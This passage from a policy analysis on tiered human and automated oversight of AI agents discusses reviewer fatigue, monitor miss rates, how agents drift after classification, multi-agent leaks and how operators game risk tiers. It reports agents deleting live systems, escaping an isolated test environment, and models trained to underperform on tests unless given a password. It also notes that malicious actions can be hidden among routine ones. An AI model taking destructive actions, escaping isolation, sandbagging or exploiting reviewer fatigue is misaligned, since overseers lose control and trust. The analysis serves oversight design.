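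The formula gives every action the same expected harm, but tiers are meant to separate actions whose expected harm differs. It also assumes that a review always prevents the harm. If reviewers stop only a share *q* of harmful actions, a review is worth its cost when *q* × *h* is greater than *c*. At $2 a review, a perfect reviewer is worth paying for when the expected harm is above $2, but a reviewer who stops 14% of harmful actions is worth paying for only when it is above about $14. Poor reviewing is therefore a reason to stop reviewing minor actions, but not to drop approval for an action with an expected loss of thousands of dollars.

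### Do reviewers catch dangerous actions?

Approval is less reliable because people tend to trust what a machine proposes (automation bias) and pay less attention as requests pile up (alert fatigue).

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test, in which it gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request partway through with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A model that automatically checks each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

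The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for its own automated reviewer. But even if real users caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss almost half.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 21% approved by default and 34% had become less careful over time. However, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so many already sort actions into informal tiers.

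*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments in their last tenth of reviews than in their first tenth. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. This looks like declining attention, but the agents may also have improved, and the study did not directly measure code quality.

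Even an alert reviewer may not have enough information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The request names an approved recipient and an ordinary file, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

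They asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original rule and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

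Better information seems to help considerably, though the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. With only 12 decisions, the volunteers had little time to tire. They also saw far more unsafe requests than a real reviewer would, which may have kept them alert. Their decisions took much less than the two minutes in the example above, so real reviews may take less staff time and be less thorough.

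Most commercial products show the reviewer little more than a raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show what the script will do.

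In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) used a simulation to show how extra approvals could make an agent less safe. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When this reviewer had to check all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the system sent only the riskiest 64% of actions for review. Turan assumed this decline in reliability rather than measuring it in people, so the exact percentages mean little. But the simulation shows how routine requests can use up a reviewer's attention, leaving less for dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones.

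### Tests of tiered rules

No published study appears to have measured harm or cost before and after an organisation introduced tiers. The closest study is Yan's experiment, in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user asked for.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an automated reviewer let some actions through and referred the rest. Members of the third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. These rules work like tiers for actions.

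The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the third group blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed everything and 54% in the group with automated review. The third group also did not reliably save time over either of the others, counting the time it took to set the rules.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among those who reviewed everything. Yan can't say why, but setting a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the danger. In this test, a "never" rule for private data would have stopped every unwanted reading of it without blocking anything the task required, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

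The experiment gives reason not to assume that fewer requests will make people more careful, but it isn't a fair test of a scheme like Dayos's. Novices set the rules using four broad categories, and 18 actions are too few to cause much fatigue.

Anthropic also compared real coding sessions flagged by its safety systems. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users were not randomly assigned to a type of review, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A company could learn more by introducing tiers in one department at a time, in random order, and comparing harmful actions, repair costs and staff hours before and after.

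### Should high tiers require approval?

Some actions leave no time to correct a mistake, which is the best reason to require approval. A coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database in about nine seconds, so an off-switch would have been little use. IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. A simulated user prevented all the harm in the rebuilt incidents, and even a less careful real user might stop some irreversible deletions.

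Anthropic argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and notes that experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. The company warns, in a passage quoted on the website jc-aiwiki, that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its test of dangerous commands supports this warning, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run with fewer interruptions.

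The argument is weaker for agents that nobody watches, such as B. Even when users watch, more frequent interruptions don't show that they notice the dangerous actions in time.

Anthropic and IMDA disagree, but their positions overlap. IMDA doesn't recommend approval for every action, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. A legal requirement for human approval of a short list of severe, irreversible actions would fit both positions and produce few enough requests for someone to read them properly. Outside that list, companies could choose their own method of oversight if they can show that it works.

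Users could approve a plan instead of each action. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but 3% of permission requests, so they seem to think harder about plans. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have spotted a danger, and the agent may depart from an approved plan.

A second model can also take over the approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent uses one to review actions that cross the boundary of its sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its reviewer blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. That may be good enough for the middle tier, where people can repair most mistakes, but it is a weak safeguard by itself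 against an irreversible deletion.

### Tiering agents or tiering actions

A single tier for a whole agent is simple to record, but it treats harmless and dangerous actions alike. If B needed approval for everything, staff would have to approve each duplicate it flagged as well as each deletion. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) instead suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some altogether. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) likewise chooses a level for each task. Reavis leaves open whether one system can have several levels and how anyone would audit them.

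Tiering actions requires many more decisions about which tier each one belongs in. Yan had a language model sort tools by their names and descriptions, then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. These rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Even a correct label may be too coarse, because the same database tool can fix a spelling mistake or delete a table.

Action tiers can also miss harm that builds up over several steps, as with the invoice file. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. When it could block actions, it reduced one agent's unsafe effects from 43% to 5%. A company that tiers single actions probably needs a similar monitor, at least where private data could leave its systems.

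The choice also affects what a regulator can inspect.

| | Whole agents in tiers | Single actions in tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Records to request | A list of agents, with the evidence for each tier and who authorised it | A list of actions, with the rule for each |
| Test to run | Compare the agent's credentials and tools with its stated profile | Try a forbidden action on a test copy |
| What logs can confirm | Whether the required reviews took place | Whether each action received the approval it needed |
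| What is easy to miss | A dangerous action by a low-tier agent | Harm from several permitted actions together |

A regulator could assign tiers to both agents and actions. An agent's tier could determine who must authorise it and how often someone inspects it, while an action's tier could determine whether a person has to approve that step.

Under either approach, logged approvals don't show that anyone read the requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer in each risk tier. When requests exceed that limit, the system would slow down or pause low-priority agents. Companies would track approvals per hour, the time spent on each and how often reviewers overrule the agent. A low rate of overruling can mean that the agent works well or that reviewers have stopped paying attention.

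A regulator could tell these explanations apart by planting errors. It could have B's owner slip 20 obviously wrong deletions into the approval queue over a month, with the system set to discard them whatever the reviewer decides. If staff approved 15 of the 20, the regulator would have good reason not to count their approval as a safeguard.

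## What happens when an agent changes after it is classified?

A test with planted errors measures the oversight of agent B only in the month of the test. B may have a new tool or a new model by the next month, and its tier may no longer be right a few months later.

The simplest change is a new tool. Suppose the company gives B an email tool so that it can tell customers about merged accounts. An engineer may have added only one line to a configuration file, but B can now send data out, which was the one part of Willison's lethal trifecta it lacked.

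Other changes happen without any action by the company. Narayanan and Nagaraj note that a model's provider can update it on its own schedule, so an agent that passed its tests yesterday may be running on a different model today. An update is a reason to repeat the tests but not to raise the agent's tier automatically, because it may make the agent safer.

Memory can change an agent's risk even when its settings stay the same. If A kept notes between sessions, its user might paste in a confidential contract on Monday. A might then read a hostile web page on Thursday with a summary of the contract still in its notes, even though its profile would list only public web pages.

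Users of some coding agents can also switch to automatic approval in the middle of a session. This changes how much the agent does between points of user involvement, which Wang and colleagues treat as fixed at deployment. They conclude that the same model can fail differently on the same task in different set-ups. Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approvals more often than new users do, so an agent may lose much of its supervision just because its user gets used to it.

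### The Kiro outage

An agent's reach can also depend on who is running it. In December 2025, some AWS customers in mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a *Financial Times* account based on four people familiar with the matter. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS had treated the agent as an extension of the engineer and given it the same permissions. The engineer also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

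Amazon disputes the cause, blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and arguing that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. It describes the interruption as brief and extremely limited, and reports no customer inquiries about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

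The newspaper reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Amazon also disputed AI's role in later outages, saying that only one of them involved AI and that AI was not the cause. But internal documents seen by two news organisations had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor.

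Both sides say the engineer in the December outage had very broad permissions and didn't need a second reviewer, but they disagree about what to call the cause. Amazon is right that someone with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, though a person might have hesitated before doing that to fix a bug. Its point about Kiro's default setting doesn't establish whether Kiro asked anyone that day. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro "bypassed" the two-person sign-off, which makes the agent sound more devious than it does in the newspaper's account, where the engineers didn't need that sign-off.

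A tool like Kiro is hard to assign to a tier because its reach depends on the user who starts it. The same agent can reach far more when an administrator starts it than when a trainee with read-only access does. Its reach also grows when its user is promoted or joins an emergency rota, and the people responsible for the agent may not hear about the change.

Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, which makes sense whichever explanation of the cause is correct. Another remedy is to give the agent its own login, with fewer permissions than the person who runs it. AWS previewed separate identities for agents in December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026).

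### Declared and effective reach

If an agent's declared reach includes anything outside its effective reach, the company does some unnecessary oversight. Leaving part of the effective reach undeclared is more serious, because nobody considered that part when choosing the tier.

Scores usually depend on *D*. The formula in *Recursive Governance* counts the tools an agent has registered, not the calls it makes while running, so it leaves out unregistered tools. A command line counts as one tool whether it gives access to a single folder or, through a saved login, to the company's whole cloud account.

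Activity logs help, but they record only the access an agent has used. If B's log shows a change to the billing records and its profile lists only customer records, the profile is wrong. But B may be able to change the billing records even if the log shows no such change. To find out, an administrator has to list what B's login permits or try the change on a test copy.

Isolation can also fail. Perez recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested in an isolated environment reached outside systems, including Hugging Face's. A tier based on isolation is therefore valid only while the agent remains isolated.

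Reviewers could assign a sandboxed agent two tiers, one for when the sandbox works and one for when it fails. For agent A the two might be close, since it holds no passwords. An agent that looks for security flaws might go from the lowest tier to the highest, which would give its owner good reason to test the sandbox regularly and set an alarm for any outside connection.

### Two moderate agents, one leak

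Suppose a company has a research agent that reads confidential files and passes summaries of them to a correspondence agent, which answers customer email.

| | Reads confidential files | Reads text from strangers | Sends messages outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | Yes | No | No |
| Correspondence agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each agent passes Meta's Rule of Two by itself, but together they have all three properties. A stranger could email the correspondence agent to ask for next quarter's prices, and it could get them from the research agent and send them back. Information could also leak without an attacker if the correspondence agent put a summary about one customer into a reply to another.

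The reviewer has to combine the two agents' profiles first and then assign a tier to the result, which can be higher than either agent's own. ARC instead gives the whole system the highest tier of any member, so two Tier 2 agents would make a Tier 2 system even if their combined profile called for a higher tier.

Narayanan and Nagaraj describe the same weakness in testing, where each agent passes alone because its test did not include the others. Their system blocks agents that depend on a failed one, but this would not stop the leak because neither agent has failed. However, their inventory also records which agents depend on which, and a reviewer could use it to look for any path from confidential files to an outgoing message. The inventory relies on the dependencies that agents declare, so it could miss a connection between two agents that only share a folder.

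An update that would be harmless in isolation can also become dangerous when AI systems are combined. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One scores each patient's risk before surgery. Another uses the score when advising on anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. A fourth uses the alarms to help manage beds and discharges.

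The vendor of the scoring system then retrains it on more recent patients, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the anaesthetic and alarm systems were validated on the old scores. If a patient who used to count as high-risk now scores lower, the ward alarm becomes less sensitive for that patient and may sound too late, even though nobody has changed the alarm system. These four systems may not be agents, but agents that pass results to each other have the same problem.

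The unit of classification should be the workflow, meaning the whole path from a request to its last effect, because it includes the combinations that cause the harm. The hospital is in the best position to see that path because it connected the parts. An inventory of single agents is easy to keep, but it misses both the email leak and the late alarm. Classifying each vendor's system works when one company supplies everything, but the hospital has more than one supplier.

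It therefore seems best to assign tiers to workflows, whether or not anyone split the work up on purpose. Credentials still need to be recorded for each agent, because administrators can remove them at that level. If an agent uses a single login for several workflows, it brings its most dangerous permission into even the most trivial one, and that workflow's low tier is wrong. Separate logins for each workflow would fix this, but they would take more work to administer.

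### Listed triggers for a new review

The most direct remedy is to keep fixed tiers and list the changes that require a new review. For example, a new tool or environment invalidates Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificate. A company's list might look like this for the changes described so far.

| Change | Where someone could see it | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or connection | Configuration file | Review before the agent can use it |
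| New model version | The provider's version number | Repeat the tests, and review the tier if the results differ |
| Accumulated memory | The agent's stored notes | Clear them between tasks, or classify the agent by the most sensitive thing it keeps |
| Automatic approval | The user's settings | Block it in high tiers, or assume from the start that it is on |
| Permissions inherited from a person | The person's role in the access system | Give the agent its own login |
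| New link between agents | Message logs and shared folders | Classify the combined workflow |

Software can detect some changes to an agent after it is classified. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's design, a scanner reads each agent's configuration on a schedule and whenever someone changes it. Three events can change an agent's status automatically: a new model version, the failure of an agent it depends on, and a shift in its reasoning. An agent that loses its approved status cannot run. This process is quick, but scanning configuration files won't reveal what has built up in an agent's memory or that the engineer running it now has a broader role.

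### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" to an AI system can trigger new legal duties. This is a change made after the system is on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect whether the system still meets those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, a customer who makes such a change to a high-risk system can become responsible for the provider's obligations.

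Schnurr tests the definition on a retailer whose system ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also uses it to judge staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the change is likely to be substantial. Other cases are harder:

- the retailer uses the same system for every job it advertises;
- it retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications;
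- it changes the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings page;
- the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version.

Much depends on what the original assessment covered, and Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to write it. A provider that plans for many changes has to assess more at the start but reassess less later. His paper comes from the think tank CERRE, and its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the project. Those companies have an interest in where the threshold falls, but his examples are useful whichever side one takes.

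For agents, the larger gap is that the rule compares a high-risk system with its own assessment. B is not high-risk, so it has no assessment to depart from, and doubling its permissions would not count as a substantial modification. General-purpose assistants have the same problem. Schnurr considers a provider that adds planning and tool use to an assistant, which might then end up doing high-risk work that nobody deployed it to do. He calls the Act's test for a change of purpose "not well-suited" to this case because it depends on someone making a deliberate choice.

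The timing rules can also discourage companies from changing their systems. The European Commission explains that systems in use before a cut-off date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 anyway. A company might therefore put off a redesign that would make its system safer.

Singapore's framework does not assign agents to tiers, so after a change, a company would reassess the agent against the ten risk factors. Most of the changes in the table above would affect at least one of them. For instance, a new tool affects the scope of actions, and automatic approval affects autonomy. Since the guidance is voluntary, the company decides when a change is big enough to justify a reassessment.

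### Tracking movement instead of fixing a category

*Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) proposes "dimensional governance", in which overseers continuously track who makes the decisions, how far the system runs without people, and who is accountable for the result. When an agent crosses a threshold on one of these dimensions, its oversight should change. For example, once people can no longer check every output, they should check statistical samples instead.

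The method is most useful for gradual changes that no configuration file records. A hospital may introduce a diagnostic tool as advice, and a year later its doctors may hardly ever overrule it. The tool is then making the decisions in practice, even though it is still labelled "advisory". Engin and Hand suggest regular audits of how often clinicians override it. A falling rate is ambiguous, so the hospital would also need to check some of the accepted advice.

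Engin and Hand compare their thresholds to the cut-offs that lenders apply to credit scores and adjust with the economy. The comparison is imperfect because a lender can move its own cut-off, since it bears the loss, while a company with a legal duty needs to know what the threshold will be when its product is ready. They concede that rules which change too quickly create "regulatory uncertainty and operational confusion". They propose a hybrid in which fixed categories, such as the AI Act's, set the minimum level of oversight and tracking adjusts the level within each category.

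They also acknowledge that nobody has a standard way to measure an agent's position on these dimensions. None of the three dimensions directly records what an agent's credentials allow, so a company that tracked only these could miss a misconfigured role like the one behind the Kiro outage.

Continuous tracking can also raise false alarms. Narayanan and Nagaraj's monitor compares an agent's written reasoning with samples from when it was approved, at least 500 of them for a top-tier agent. In their simulation, a common way of calibrating such a monitor flagged about 90% of top-tier agents whose reasoning had not changed. A rule that tied an agent's tier directly to that monitor would have exposed most of these agents to needless reclassification. Their own calibration removed the problem, but they still don't let a single alarm trigger an irreversible response.

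### Certainty or accuracy?

Legal certainty matters most when a mistake brings a penalty, and accuracy when an agent could do immediate damage. These aims conflict less over changes in reach than the debate suggests. For example, a company, a regulator and a court can all check whether a login can now delete billing records, and that access bears directly on the possible harm. A short legal list of such changes could include wider credentials, a new way to send data out, a new link between agents, the end of isolation and the removal of a required approval.

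Gradual changes are harder to write into a statute. A court would struggle to identify the day when doctors stopped exercising judgement, or when an agent's notes became sensitive. Companies could track such changes and report them at scheduled reviews, although Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that intermittent checks let regulators oversee agents properly.

A move to a lower tier can wait for the next review, since the delay only means some extra checking and stops an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth. A move to a higher tier has to be reviewed before the agent runs with the change. If an engineer gives B access to the billing records at five in the afternoon, someone has to review the change before the timer starts B at two in the morning, or B should run with its old login that night.

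## Can an operator get a lower tier without lowering the risk?

Running B with its old login for a night lowers the risk, because B then can't touch the billing records. Its owner could also lower B's autonomy rating by naming as approver a colleague who accepts everything B proposes. This is a nominal reclassification, because it changes B's description but not what can go wrong. Removing a permission is a real reclassification, and a good scheme should lower the tier for it.

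A change lowers the risk if it makes the worst plausible failure less likely or less severe. The table applies this test to three changes. With the figures assumed earlier, B's worst failure costs $500,000 and happens once in 10,000 runs. The better of the two approvers refuses 13.6% of dangerous commands, the same share as the testers in Anthropic's experiment. The last row assumes that B can only list duplicates, and that a bad list costs $5,000 before staff notice.

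| Change to B | Chance of the worst failure in one run | Cost of that failure | Expected loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | $500,000 | $50 |
| An approver who accepts everything | 1 in 10,000 | $500,000 | $50 |
| An approver who refuses 13.6% of dangerous requests | 0.86 in 10,000 | $500,000 | $43 |
| No write access | 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | $0.50 |

The formula in *Recursive Governance*, where one autonomy point moves B from Tier 1 to Tier 2, would give both approvers the same credit.

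The test depends only on the direction of the change, so a reviewer can often apply it without knowing the failure rate. But an operator can argue about what is "plausible", so the reviewer should write down the failure before hearing what the operator proposes to change. The reviewer should also count the harm to everyone. Otherwise, a supplier could pass the test with a contract that makes its customers bear the loss.

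Some useful changes fail the test. Better name matching might halve B's everyday mistakes without affecting the chance that it empties the table. That could justify a lighter routine audit, but not a lower tier.

### Six routes to a lower tier

Each of these routes can be real or nominal.

| Route | What it exploits | When it lowers the risk | How easily an outsider can detect the nominal version |
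|---|---|---|---|
| A human approver | Autonomy | The approver refuses dangerous requests | Fairly easily, with planted errors |
| A narrow stated purpose | Intended purpose | The tools reject anything outside that purpose | Easily on a test copy, but not from documents |
| One agent split into several | Blast radius and connectivity, if reviewers rate each agent alone | One fault can't affect all the parts | With difficulty, unless someone records the links |
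| A move to the user's device | Deployment locus | The device holds no logins to other systems | Only with access to the device |
| Responsibility passed to the customer | Who owes the duties, not a property of the agent | The customer can limit the agent, and does | Easily in the contract, but less easily in practice |
| A score just below a cut-off | The rule for combining ratings | The agent can do less than before | With difficulty for one agent, more easily across many |

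Splitting one agent into several is the hardest to judge, because the list of agents and permissions doesn't show whether they could all fail before anyone checks. Suppose B's owner replaces it with ten agents, each with a login for a different 5,000 of the 50,000 customer records. Each agent's blast radius is a tenth of B's. But if all ten follow the same faulty instruction on the same night, the company still loses 50,000 records. If one agent runs each night and someone checks the result before the next one starts, the company loses 5,000.

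B's supplier could easily state a narrow purpose, calling it a tool for finding duplicates although it also merges and deletes them. The EU AI Act gives suppliers a reason to do this, since they decide for themselves whether a listed use qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption for minor tasks. A supplier could also ship B with deletion switched off and explain in the manual how to switch it on. The product would then look harmless as shipped, but any customer who followed the manual would have the original B.

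Moving an agent to a laptop can make it safer if the laptop holds no important files or saved logins. But the company might lose the central log that an auditor would have read.

An operator can also lower a score without misreporting anything. B has four tools that make irreversible changes, so it scores 29.6 in *Recursive Governance* and just reaches Tier 1, which starts at 28.5. If an engineer combined two of those tools into one, B's score would fall to 27.6 and B would move to Tier 2, even though it could still make the same changes. To catch this, a reviewer would have to list what each tool can do instead of counting tools.

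### Avoision under the EU AI Act

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) searched the EU AI Act for loopholes of this kind. They call exploiting them "avoision" because it falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They included only strategies that comply with the letter of the Act, defeat its purpose and save the company money.

A lower tier can save an operator a lot of money. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. The EU AI Act's maximum fines, €35 million or 7% of global revenue, discourage open violations, so a company may prefer to satisfy the wording of the law at the lowest cost.

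They group the strategies by what a company tries to escape: the Act as a whole, some of its duties through an exemption, or a more demanding category. To escape the Act, a company might add a "veneer" of human review and argue that the system has no real autonomy. This argument looks weak, because the Act's definition of an AI system covers "varying levels of autonomy" and lists recommendations among the outputs. To use an exemption, a company might describe commercial development as scientific research, or release a model as open source but withhold what others need to use it.

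The strategies that target categories are closest to the problem of tiers for agents.

| Category | Possible strategy | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Present a product for schools as a general-purpose model with education among its many uses | Lighter duties than for a high-risk system |
| Risk category | Choose flattering tests, make the model underperform on them, or keep its training below the Act's computing threshold | No extra duties for systemic risk |
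| Operator: the provider | Define the intended purpose narrowly | A customer who goes beyond it takes over the provider's duties |
| Operator: the deployer | Change the system's behaviour through prompts instead of retraining | An argument that the change is not a "substantial modification" |

A model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations counts as posing systemic risk. A developer could stay below that threshold by training a small model to imitate a larger one. It is also technically possible to make a model underperform on purpose. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4 and Claude to perform at a chosen level on a test when the prompt contained a password.

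The strategy for deployers works especially well with agents, because a technical change that may look small can greatly extend an agent's reach. For example, a company can turn a note-drafting agent into one that files insurance claims by giving it new instructions and a new tool, without training anything.

The first strategy may already be harder to use than in 2025, because the European Commission has drafted guidelines on systems that providers present as broadly useful.

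The taxonomy describes strategies companies could use but doesn't measure how often they use them. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little such conduct has been documented under the Act so far, and that courts may reject some of the strategies. They support many of the strategies with cases from other fields, such as a 2001 car that Chrysler designed to count as a light truck under less burdensome environmental rules. Evidence on the high-risk category will also take time, since companies have little reason to avoid duties that don't apply until December 2027.

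### Tesla and SAE Level 2

California's rules on self-driving cars have a longer record. They cover SAE levels 3 to 5 but not level 2 systems, which a driver has to watch.

The boundary affects how much a regulator learns. According to Government Technology, companies such as Waymo and Zoox used professionally trained test drivers and reported all crashes to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), along with "disengagements", when the system failed or needed the driver to intervene. Tesla did not have to do this for its Full Self-Driving software, because the DMV treated the software as driver assistance.

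Tesla had described "Full Self-Driving" to the regulator as a Level 2 system. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reports on two letters from late 2020. In the first, Tesla listed things the test version could not recognise or respond to, including emergency vehicles and construction zones. In the second, it wrote that even the full release "will continue to be an SAE Level 2" feature. The Deep Dive quotes Tesla's reason, which was that it did not expect changes that would make the system responsible for the whole task of driving.

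Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was publicly predicting full autonomy within the year. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021) quotes a DMV memo about a meeting with the company's director of Autopilot software. According to the memo, the director told officials that one of Musk's tweets did not match "engineering reality".

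Experts disagreed about whether level 2 was the right class for Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2021), agreed with the classification "to a point". He considered that the software functioned as driver assistance, because it needed an attentive driver, but was intended to become automated driving. Widen and Koopman, in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, argued that states should classify it at level 3 or 4. Under that classification, Tesla's use of ordinary customers as testers on public roads would have been unlawful.

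The California DMV began to reconsider how it regulated Tesla's public self-driving test. Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022) reports that moving to the autonomous class would have required Tesla to disclose all crashes on public roads, even those under manual control.

The DMV's formal case against Tesla, however, was about advertising. The department filed accusations in November 2023 and ruled in December 2025 that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the dealer suspension. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California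 marketing and kept its dealer licence, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

The ruling supports the level 2 classification, because the DMV found that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles. Tesla's penalty was for overstating the software's abilities to customers, not for understating them to the regulator.

The boundary mattered again when Tesla started a ride service in the San Francisco area in July 2025. Insurance Journal's *No Mention of Robotaxi as Tesla Launches Ride-Hailing in San Francisco* (2025) notes that supervised driving software needs no autonomous-vehicle permit in California. An official at the state's Public Utilities Commission said in an interview reported by Gizmodo that the service runs on the kind of permit limousine companies use. Tesla therefore doesn't have to submit the same safety and driving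 data as Waymo and Zoox.

Tesla opposed extending those reports to level 2 services and called the reports burdensome, according to The News Wheel's *Tesla Is Not Running a Robotaxi Service in California, State Regulator Confirms*. In a filing to the commission, Tesla (2026) said it did not oppose reasonable rules for such services but wanted the commission to consider them separately.

California has since changed its definition. The old rules excluded driver assistance that needed a person's "constant control or active monitoring" (California DMV, 2025). The new rules, adopted in April 2026, drop that exclusion. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* covers vehicles "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at level 3 or above, and having a person monitor a test vehicle doesn't change its class. The department can also use any relevant information to classify a vehicle. California DMV's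 *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) gives manufacturers' demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media sources as examples.

The new wording may still exclude Tesla's software, since the definition also requires that a vehicle can operate without a person controlling or monitoring it. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (August 2026) still described the software as level 2.

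The comparison with agents holds only in part. Tesla's software did need a driver, so its description was not a sham. The driver also sits in the car and is responsible for it, and so has a stronger reason to pay attention than an office worker approving B's merges. The comparison is strongest on reporting, because a company that places its product in the lower class also gives the regulator less of the data that could show the class is wrong. A regulator would have the same difficulty if B's owner could stop submitting approval logs by declaring that a person approves everything.

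### Companies just below a threshold

When a duty starts at an exact number, gaming can show up in statistics. Many French labour laws apply to firms with 50 or more employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that French firms between 1995 and 2007 clustered just below that size. It estimated that the laws' cost to firms was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

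We can't tell real changes from nominal ones by bunching alone. A firm with 49 employees may have stopped hiring, or it may have moved work to contractors or a second company. Even the real change can be bad for workers, because a firm that could have grown did not, but a real limit on an agent may be what the regulator wants. If a higher tier started at 1,000 records per run and many companies capped their agents at 999, most of those caps would reduce the possible damage, although an agent capped at 999 is hardly safer than one capped at 1,001.

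A regulator with a register of agents could look for the same pattern. Suppose about 40 agents would normally score within one point below a cut-off and about 38 within one point above it. If the register showed 70 below and 8 above, about 30 agents would probably have moved down. The regulator wouldn't know which 30, but it could audit the agents just below the cut-off first and check whether their permissions had changed.

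Bunching may be easier with agents than with firms. Other agencies, such as tax offices, keep their own records of a firm's staff, but an agent's impact rating of 8 instead of 9 may be recorded only in the operator's file. So although the French figures show that firms respond to a costly threshold, they aren't a basis for predicting how many operators would do so or by what means.

### Closing the routes

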